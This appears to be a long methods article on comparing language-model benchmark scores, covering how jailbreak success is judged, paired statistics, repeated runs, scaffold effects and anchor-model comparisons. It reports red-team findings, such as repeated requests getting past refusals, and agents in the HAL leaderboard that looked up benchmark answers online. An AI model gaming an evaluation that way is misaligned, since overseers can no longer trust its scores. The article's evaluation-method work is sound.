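Some testers still use keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues compared this rule with a trained classifier and a language model judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each, or 150 cases per attack. For one attack, the rates were:

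| Evaluator | Successes out of 150 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model judge | 4 | 2.7% |

This attack ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the model judge. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal, but they don't help with the request.

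The model judge wasn't always the strictest, though. For another attack, the classifier found no successes and the judge found 56. Nobody had checked this judge against human labels, and the same language model was also used in two of the attacks, including the one it ranked first. The 2.7% is therefore more believable than the 96.0%, but the judge's ranking of the attacks needs confirmation.

The researchers also sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to one model 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once under keyword matching. That share was 80% under the classifier, 50% under the judge, and about 42% in a person's informal reading. Repeating a request seems to get past the model's refusals fairly often, but half or more of the successes under keyword matching were probably false.

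*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published evaluators with human labels on two sets of answers. JADES was the most accurate on both, matching the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 answers in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. It splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. The JailbreakBench evaluator, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, matched the human labels on 85.5% of the second set.

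Only 73 of the answers in the second set are successful attacks, so labelling every answer a failed attack would give 78% agreement. The counts below are calculated from Mu's percentages.

| Second set, 330 answers | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes found, out of 73 | 67 | 55 |
| False successes | 10 | 30 |
| Attack success rate (22.1% by human labels) | 23.3% | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench missed 18 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. These errors partly cancel, so its overall success rate is less than 4 points too high. But more than a third of the successes it reported are false, and if most of those came from one attack, that attack would look much stronger than it is.

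The teams that made the two sets had each proposed one of the six evaluators, so each set might favour its own team's design. JADES also did best on the other team's set, so this can't fully explain its lead. Both sets are in English, and Mu ran five of the evaluators on the same language model, though some of their developers had used a different one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges much less reliable. It ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. It then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. One of them, HarmBench's classifier, had agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set.

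Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the audit as harmful. Clear refusals, which are easy to grade, were mostly missing, so the result doesn't show that judges perform this badly on all answers. But flagged answers count as successes, so flagging harmless ones inflates attack success rates.

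In one example from the audit, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. That attack made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The correction is rough because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed as harmless, so it can't account for real successes that the judge missed.

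Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. CAISI, a centre within NIST, measures compliance and the amount of relevant detail separately in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), since a model may comply without giving any useful information. For malicious requests about computer security, the most effective public attack tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so an attack can get past a refusal and still make the answer less useful.

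### When one failure is enough

Defenders of such tests can reply that the tests are often meant only to show that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exclude testing for that purpose from their criticism. A single harmful answer, once a person has checked it, proves that the safeguards can fail, no matter how many tries the attack needed, whether the requests were representative, or how accurate the judge is on average.

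One confirmed failure is enough for a developer looking for weaknesses to repair, or for a company that has promised not to release a model if a certain failure is possible. But showing which of two models fails more often, or whether a repair has made failures rarer, requires comparable rates.

Any one of Cisco's 50 successes, if genuine, shows that R1's safeguards could fail. The claim that R1 was less safe than o1 depends on the rates, but the gap is so wide that judging errors are unlikely to explain it. If R1's true rate had been 26%, like o1's, the judge would have had to flag all 37 of R1's harmless answers as harmful. In a later NIST test, a newer version of R1 responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for US reference models.

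Both tests therefore support the same broad conclusion about DeepSeek's safeguards. But the newer R1's lower rate, 94% instead of 100%, doesn't show that it was safer, because the requests and the attack may also have differed.

Failing to find a harmful answer proves much less than finding one. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts to attack a system did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Even if future attempts are independent and of exactly the same kind, 6,000 failures are compatible with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

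## Why scores from one common run compare better, and how to make one

A team that tests two models itself, on the same items with the same settings and grader, avoids most of the differences that arise between separate studies. A simple breakdown of a score shows which differences disappear and which remain:

score = model ability + study effect + model-by-study interaction + chance error

Model ability here means a model's average score over all reasonable ways of running the benchmark. The study effect is how much a study's subset, version, settings and judge raise or lower every model's score. The model-by-study interaction is the further amount by which they raise or lower a particular model's score, for instance because the scaffold suits that model.

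### What cancels and what remains

Suppose model A's ability on Dates, an invented benchmark, is 60 points and model B's is 63. Study 1 uses a lenient judge that adds 6 points to every score, and study 2 uses a strict one that subtracts 4. Study 1's setup also suits A a little better, and study 2's suits B. The table leaves out chance error.

| | Ability | Score in study 1 | Score in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
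| Model A | 60 | 60 + 6 + 1 = 67 | 60 − 4 − 1 = 55 |
| Model B | 63 | 63 + 6 − 1 = 68 | 63 − 4 + 1 = 60 |

B leads by 1 point in study 1 and by 5 in study 2. Each gap is 2 points off the true gap of 3. A reader who takes A's score from study 1 and B's from study 2 will see A ahead by 7 points. If the reader swaps the studies, B will appear 13 points ahead.

Subtracting two scores from the same study removes the study effect:

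A − B = difference in ability + difference in interaction + chance error

When the scores come from two studies, the difference between the study effects (10 points in this example) stays in the result. The interactions don't cancel in either case, because by definition they differ between models.

Some study effects cancel only approximately. The lenient judge in the earlier example shrank a true lead of 10 points to 7.7, but it can't reverse the models' order if its error rates are the same for both.

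### Comparing two models item by item

A common run also makes it possible to reduce the chance error. Suppose A gets 350 of 500 items right (70%) and B gets 365 (73%), with the following overlap:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 325 | 25 | 350 |
| A wrong | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

The standard errors are 2.05 points for A and 1.99 for B. If the team treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of B's lead is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or 2.9 points, and the 95% interval for that lead runs from −2.6 to 8.6 points.

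A paired comparison uses the difference on each item instead. If b items are right only for A and c only for B, out of n, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 25 and 40 this comes to 1.6 points, and the interval narrows to between −0.1 and 6.1.

The first calculation allows for the possibility that A happened to get harder items than B, which can't happen when both models answer the same ones. A hard item tends to lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged. Here 435 of the 500 items have the same result for both models. The statistics behind this are old, but Miller set them out for language model evaluations in 2024, using the correlation between the two models' results:

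SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation in this example is 0.68. Without pairing, the team would need almost 1,600 items per model to measure the gap as precisely.

Even so, the paired result doesn't settle whether B is better. If the models were equally good, each of their 65 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 40 would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

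Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For 500 items and a score of 70%, that is 2.0 points, so A and B agree more often than a typical pair. A reader who sees only the total scores from a common run can use this rule of thumb to judge the gaps. On 500 items, with scores near 70%, a lead of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance.

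Pairing reduces only chance error. If A and B had answered the same 500 items in different scaffolds, the paired interval would be just as narrow, but the difference in scaffolds could bias the estimated gap between A and B.

### Repeating the runs

Part of the remaining chance error comes from the models' own inconsistency, and repeated runs reduce it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this inconsistency in programming agents by running three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores from runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. One agent averaged 31.4%, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, so someone who ran it twice could report a 3-point improvement without changing anything.

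Setting the temperature to zero didn't make results repeatable here. The same agent still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable, and its average score fell by 11 points. Miller gives another reason to leave the temperature alone. A model that gets an item right 60% of the time may always get it right at temperature zero, while one with a 40% chance may always fail. Averaging repeated attempts could have removed the original randomness, but it can't remove the differences between items that replace it.

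Averaging several runs works better. In Miller's earlier example, where two thirds of the variance came from the model's inconsistency, averaging two runs reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four halves it.

Repeated runs help paired comparisons more than unpaired ones, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. With one unpaired run of each model, a gap has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging repeated runs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

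The next table applies the same reasoning to two models that score about 70% on 500 items. It assumes Wang's typical standard error for a single run of each model. It also assumes that the part due to the choice of items is half as large as the part due to inconsistency, which is a cautious reading of Wang's results for MATH-500. The last column gives the gap that such a test would detect four times out of five.

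| Runs per model | Standard error of the gap | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 8 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |

The calculation in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) looks more optimistic. It finds that about 9 runs are enough to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Those numbers are consistent with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs, but they don't account for variation from the choice of tasks. A team can therefore use them to plan a test of whether its agent has improved on these 500 tasks, while the table is about whether the better model would also lead on other tasks of the same kind.

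The two answers are closer when the models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare versions of one model from different points in its training, and found that the choice of items contributed only about a sixth as much error as inconsistency between answers to the same item. In that case, averaging 36 answers per item would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per item.

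### Small test sets and related items

The usual error bars are too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the truth. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code. For a model that gets 30 out of 30, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. For comparing two models on a small set, the coin-toss calculation above is safer than the usual formula.

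Items that share a source also give less information than the same number of items from separate sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When Qiu drew the 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

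A standard formula from survey research gives the factor by which the error grows:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74, so ten problems per template should increase the error by a factor of 2.8. The measured factor was larger, about 3.5, because the sample of 100 templates covered a good part of the benchmark, which made it unusually precise.

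SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, but tasks from one repository resemble each other much less than problems from one template. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. A paired comparison cancels part of this error if the same repositories are hard for both models, and Miller gives a version of the paired formula that accounts for related items.

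The choices of prompt and judge also add variation that an ordinary standard error leaves out. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

### Three common runs in practice

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest common runs for agents. The leaderboard (HAL) covers nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, including the board of 50 SWE-bench tasks discussed earlier. For the first version, the team ran nine models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more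 of these models in the same scaffold.

HAL's harness uses the same tasks, scoring code and logging for every agent, and treats the scaffold as a separate variable. This let Kapoor and colleagues compare scaffolds as well as models. On two benchmarks, they ran the same models in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on the SWE-bench tasks. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

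On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on real websites, no scaffold was best for all models. Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, though their scores were only 2 points apart.

The SWE-bench team runs a simpler suite, the "bash only" board. Every model works on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in the same minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line. The team says it doesn't tune the agent for higher scores. But the agent changes between releases, and each result lists its release number. In releases 1.x, the agent reads commands from the model's text, and the temperature is zero where the model allows it. In releases 2.x, the model issues commands through its tool-calling interface, and the team leaves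 the temperature unset. The team warns that results from the two series may not be comparable, so the board contains at least two common runs.

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines its own runs with scores from other sources and labels which are which. For its own runs, Epoch AI uses documented settings, repeats most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and lets readers open the log of each answer on most benchmarks. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Without the labels, a reader could compare Anthropic's figure with Epoch AI's score for a rival and credit Claude with 10 extra points that probably came from the settings. Epoch AI couldn't trace the cause, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

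| Suite | The same for every model | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | Tasks, scoring code, logging | Scaffold, reasoning effort |
| SWE-bench bash-only board | Tasks, tests, minimal agent | Release of the agent, temperature |
| Epoch AI's own runs | Task code, prompt, scoring | Temperature (each model's default) |

The margins on Epoch AI's main chart are one standard error to each side, so they contain the true value only about two thirds of the time. Doubling them gives 95% intervals.

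### When a common run favours one model

A common run can't remove the interaction between model and setup. The clearest example is a scaffold that suits one developer's models. If HAL had used only BrowserUse on Online Mind2Web, the Claude models would have looked better relative to OpenAI's than they did with SeeAct, even though a run with either scaffold would have given every model the same tasks and grader.

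Other shared choices can have the same effect. A shared judge may give higher scores to answers from its own family of models, although the studies described earlier found effects of only a few tenths of a point when the judge had a reference answer. A shared subset favours models that are good at the skill it emphasises, as when three quarters of the questions in Dates are about modern history. A shared formatting rule lowers the scores of only the models that don't follow it. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer follows a set format, and the older model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the 25% it would get by guessing.

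*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's results to estimate how much such interactions matter. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

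These results are compatible because they apply to different questions. Someone planning to buy Claude in BrowserUse wants to know how well that combination works, so any advantage from the match between the two should count in the score. Someone asking whether Claude is the better model wants an answer that also holds in other scaffolds, so counting that advantage would introduce an error.

Adding tasks doesn't remove it. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark rises only to

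V / (V + W/k)

where V is the variance between models' abilities, W is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of at most 0.50, two give 0.67 and four give 0.80. In HAL's data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, it would have gone from 0.148 to 0.153.

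The exact values are uncertain because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. For Online Mind2Web, for example, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the models is 0.15, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. But the leaderboard clearly needs more scaffolds before it needs more tasks.

Using several benchmarks also helps when the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full suite costs more than $47,000. Their combined estimates also agreed with the rankings from four other agent benchmarks better than HAL's average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46, though three of the four comparisons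 involved only six or seven models.

### Are rankings more dependable than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), argues that benchmarks are good for ranking models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that models' accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but their order often does. Image classifiers rank largely the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to match ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. The new ImageNet test set described earlier also fits this pattern.

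In the terms above, changing the dataset produced a large study effect and small interactions. Similarly, *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) drew language-task test sets with different mixes of items and found that the mix affected models' scores more than their ranking. Hardy and colleagues also found that HAL's scores were less reliable than its rankings on every benchmark.

Hardt extends the claim to today's language models only with conditions. The image classifiers were all trained on the same data, but language models are trained on different and mostly unknown data, which for some models may include material much closer to the test. Hardt compares this to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees, and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. This is possible only when testers can train the models.

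Adding weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can also change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. B beats A on two of them and A beats B on the third, so B leads with an average place of 1.33 to A's 1.67. Then two weak models join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between A and B on the third, so B drops to fourth there. B's average place is now 2.0, and A leads even though neither model has changed. Averaging the scores instead of the places avoids this particular problem.

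Some recent evidence goes against Hardt's claim more directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings of models with those from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four that require the answer to match a label exactly. The researchers attribute the low correlation to the prompts, because HELM's include solved examples and theirs did not. But the two suites had only three models in common, and with three models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The averages are therefore rough, though the contrast is consistent with how LLaMA's MMLU score changed when the harness did.

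*BenchBrowser* (2026) tested whether models rank the same way on different items meant to measure the same ability. For a given use, it retrieved items from many benchmarks, ranked models on them, and compared that ranking with the one from an established test. Agreement was often low, and sometimes close to zero or negative. Small samples don't explain this, because equally small samples of the established test mostly gave a stable ranking. The researchers suspect that benchmarks with the same stated purpose define the ability differently.

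Rankings seem reliable when the models' scores are far apart and the models differ in few other ways, as with the image classifiers. They are less reliable for language models with similar scores, especially if the two studies used different prompts or scaffolds. Hardt's argument is a good reason to trust the order of models within a study more than their scores. It gives much less support to an order assembled from several studies, because each score includes its own study's effect.

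### Running a comparison

The following steps keep the study effect the same for every model and reduce chance error enough to measure the gap of interest.

1. **Fix the items, version, settings and judge before running anything.** The written plan should list the item identifiers, the benchmark's version, the prompt, token limit and scaffold, the number of attempts, the judge's exact snapshot and prompt, and the rule for runs that crash. A team that makes these choices after seeing results can end up with the setup that favours its own model without intending to. The plan should also include the smallest gap that the test could detect. If the team can afford only part of a benchmark, it should spread the items over many sources. Qiu found that public results from just ten earlier systems predicted fairly well how much precision a typical new evaluation on SWE-bench Verified would lose by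 using few repositories.

2. **Run the baselines again.** Copying a rival's score from its paper brings the study effect back into the comparison. A team that runs a rival's system itself may set it up badly, as Zep accused Mem0 of doing, so it helps to ask the rival's developers to check the configuration. Another good check is to reproduce one published score with its original settings before changing anything.

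3. **Repeat the runs, and run all the models in the same period.** Four runs per model remove much of the error due to inconsistency. The dates matter because, as Kapoor and colleagues found, some providers replace a model without changing its name, and some services deliver differently compressed copies of a model under one name.

4. **Read the logs.** When Kapoor and colleagues searched HAL's logs with the help of a language model, they discovered that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included actual test items among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard them. On another benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the answer online. Scores alone would have shown neither problem.

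5. **Compare the models by item.** For each pair of models, the report should give the gap, its paired standard error and the number of items that only one of them got right. If the result is meant to apply to models and not just to complete systems, the team should repeat the comparison in at least one other scaffold, or with another judge, and report whether the order changes.

6. **Publish the results for every item, with a changelog.** Wang asks leaderboards to release item-level results, ideally with several answers per item, so that outsiders can measure the error themselves. Both Wang and Qiu relied on such data from SWE-bench. The changelog should say which scores each change affects and whether the team has re-run the older models.

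Publishing everything is risky because developers may train later models on the released answers. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can view its logs, to block automated collection. For FrontierMath, it shows only the logs for the ten public problems.

### Official guidance and a shared format

NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers much of this. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so developers can still run and report their tests differently. In AI 800-3, the companion NIST report from February 2026 mentioned earlier, Keller and colleagues fit a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The model estimates how hard each item is and how much of the variation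 comes from each source, and in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than the usual formulas.

In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best-practice document. NAAIMES (2026) does not cover red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or how to interpret results. The network says its advice also applies to many agent tests, but refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for guidance on scaffolds and agent reliability.

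NIST has also started to organise common runs. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme in which developers submit models for testing on unseen data. The programme begins with image analysis, so it won't soon replace the benchmarks that developers quote for chatbots and programming agents.

For results that already exist, researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere have created a shared record format called Every Eval Ever. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record has four blocks: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and what the score means. Contributors can also add the results for each test item. Conversion tools accept the output of three common evaluation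 harnesses, and the database has taken in results in 31 formats from about 2,200 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones.

In the records, model providers named the platform that served their model in only 2% of cases and gave settings such as the temperature in less than 25%. The format lets contributors leave these fields blank because the project would otherwise have to reject most of the existing results. Two records in the same format may therefore still come from setups that nobody can match.

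The project's researchers re-ran models on tasks from HELM's leaderboards. Most results agreed with the official ones, and the researchers traced the mismatches to specific faults in procedure. If two records for the same model and benchmark conflict, the database keeps both, and contributors can't delete or silently overwrite either.

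## Comparing published scores when nothing can be re-run

Most people who compare two models have only two published scores. They can't rerun the models because the test costs too much or a developer has withdrawn one of them, and the papers rarely include results for each item. They can still check what each paper discloses, calculate how far the known differences between the studies could have moved the scores, and look for a third model that both studies tested.

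### What the papers disclose

For each score, a reader should first write down the number of items, the split and version, the exact model, the date of the run, the scaffold, the token and effort limits, the number of attempts, the counting rule and the grader. Some entries will usually stay blank.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite. They audited twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older sets of fixed questions or exercises, such as MMLU. They scored each paper on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and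 0 for none.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold row, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average, but by their own numbers the average would fall to 0.36 without it. The gap comes from the version, cost and failure rows.

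They also describe *silent subsetting*, in which a paper reports a result for a whole benchmark after running only part of it, without saying so or without explaining how its authors chose the part. The usual motive is cost. Silent subsetting is worse than an open exclusion because a reader who doesn't know how many items are missing can't calculate how much they affect the score.

A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and several scores were borderline. The text and the table also disagree about one AgentBench score, though this changes the agent average by only about 0.01. The audit's main weakness is that it covers papers that introduced benchmarks, while most readers are comparing scores from later papers, which may disclose more. The SWE-bench paper got only 0.20, partly because it came out before most of the scaffolds now used with the benchmark. The averages therefore show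 that a benchmark's original paper often can't supply details that a later paper leaves out, but they don't measure how well companies report scores today.

### Copied scores

A comparison table in a single paper may contain scores from several studies. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Before 2015, papers rarely copied scores from earlier work, but nearly 40% did so in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38.5% of the papers claimed that one method was better than another even though the systems had used different data.

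Marie and colleagues trained the same English–German system several times, changing only the maximum length of the training sentences. Lowering the limit from 120 tokens to 60 cut the BLEU score from 30.9 to 26.6. Limiting sentence length is a routine cleaning step that papers seldom describe, so someone who copied the lower score as a baseline could mistake the difference for the benefit of a new method.

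Those percentages describe one field several years ago, but the practice continues. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, Anthropic took the competitors' scores in its Claude Fable 5 system card from those companies' own publications. R&D World (2026) also combined figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in one table. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the table lists Fable 5 at 84.3% and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, at 83.4%.

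Even the model's name is ambiguous here, because Fable 5's score includes work by an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's safeguards intervene. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has the same weights but less strict safeguards, scored 88.0%, so the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by about 3.7 points, four times its lead over GPT-5.5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had the same difficulty, because Fable 5 refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

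### Which differences have a limit

Once the differences between two studies are on paper, a reader can ask how far each could have moved a score.

| Difference | Largest possible effect on a score |
|---|---|
| One study left out some items | The share of items left out |
| Some runs crashed and counted as wrong | The share of runs that crashed |
| Different judges | The share of answers on which the judges disagree, if somebody has measured it |
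| Different scaffolds, prompts or token limits | Unknown, unless somebody has measured it for this model and benchmark |
| One model trained on the test items | Unknown |

Suppose model A scored 74% on 477 of a benchmark's 500 items and model B scored 68% on all 500. By the subset bound, A's full score lies between 70.6% and 75.2%, so A leads by 2.6 to 7.2 points. Chance error adds 5.6 points on each side if the reader treats the two runs as independent. A could therefore be anywhere from 3 points behind to 13 points ahead.

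If the two studies also used different scaffolds, that range no longer holds. The reader can instead ask how large the scaffold's effect would have to be to cancel the lead. For example, a page of notes called *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 82% in a scaffold called Terminus-2 and GPT-5.4 at 75.1% in a specialised OpenAI harness. An effect of about 7 points would cancel that lead. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, so the reader can't tell from these two scores which model is better.

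A 40-point lead would be safer, but setup effects measured elsewhere are only a guide. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 80 points at low reasoning effort.

### Linking two studies through an anchor model

An anchor model is a model that both studies tested. In this example, model C is the anchor:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 73% |
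| Model C | 62% | 68% |

B's score is 3 points higher than A's. But C scored 6 points higher in study 2 than in study 1, which suggests that study 2 was easier or more lenient. Comparing each model with C in its own study gives

A's lead over B = (A − C in study 1) − (B − C in study 2) = 8 − 5 = 3 points

A is now ahead of B. If the standard errors of the two leads over C are 2.5 and 3 points, the standard error of the result is √(2.5² + 3²), or 3.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −4.7 to 10.7. Using the anchor has removed B's false lead, but the result is too imprecise to show that A is better. The formula holds when the two studies' errors are independent. If both studies ran the same items, the true standard error is usually somewhat smaller.

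Medical researchers use this method to compare two drugs that trials have tested only against a common third treatment. *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* traces it to a 1997 paper by Bucher and colleagues. According to *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons*, the method assumes that relative drug effects are the same in both studies' populations. For benchmarks, the equivalent assumption is that the score differences between C and each of A and B are the same under both setups. The subtraction removes the study effects but not the interactions, so if study 2's scaffold suits C badly, B's lead over C will be too large and A will look worse than it is.

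People often leave this assumption unstated. *Indirect Comparisons* examined 43 medical reviews that used such methods and found it in only 11.

A reader can't test the assumption with only one anchor, but a second gives a partial check. If C and another model, D, both score about 6 points higher in study 2, a general difference between the studies could plausibly explain it. If C gains 6 points and D loses 4, and these changes are larger than chance would explain, the setups favour different models and neither anchor is dependable.

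The anchor must also have been run separately in both studies. If the second paper copied C's score from the first, the two scores are identical, and the calculation just returns the raw difference between A and B. An anchor score that matches to the last decimal place in both papers may have been copied.

### Anchors near 0% or 100%

Anchors work badly when scores are close to either end of the scale. Suppose study 1 is easy, with C at 90% and A at 98%, while study 2 is hard, with C at 50% and B at 58%. A and B both lead C by 8 points, so they come out equal. But A made a fifth as many mistakes as C, while B made 84% as many. If C had scored 97% in study 1, no model could have led it by more than 3 points there.

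Comparing odds (the share right divided by the share wrong) reduces this problem. In study 1, A's odds are 98/2, or 49, and C's are 90/10, or 9, so A's are 5.4 times as high. In study 2, B's odds are only 1.4 times C's. If A's odds were also 5.4 times C's in study 2, A would score about 84% there, far above B's 58%.

Bucher's method normally uses such odds ratios, but they don't work for a score of exactly 100%, where the odds are infinite. They are also imprecise for scores near 0% or 100%. With 500 items, the standard error of the log odds is 3.6 times as large at 98% as at 50%, because the estimate at 98% depends on only about ten wrong answers. A good anchor therefore has a score near the middle of the range in both studies.

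### Linking many benchmarks

Two models may have no benchmark in common and still be connected through other models. A and C might share one benchmark, C and D a second, and D and B a third. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use all such connections at once. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

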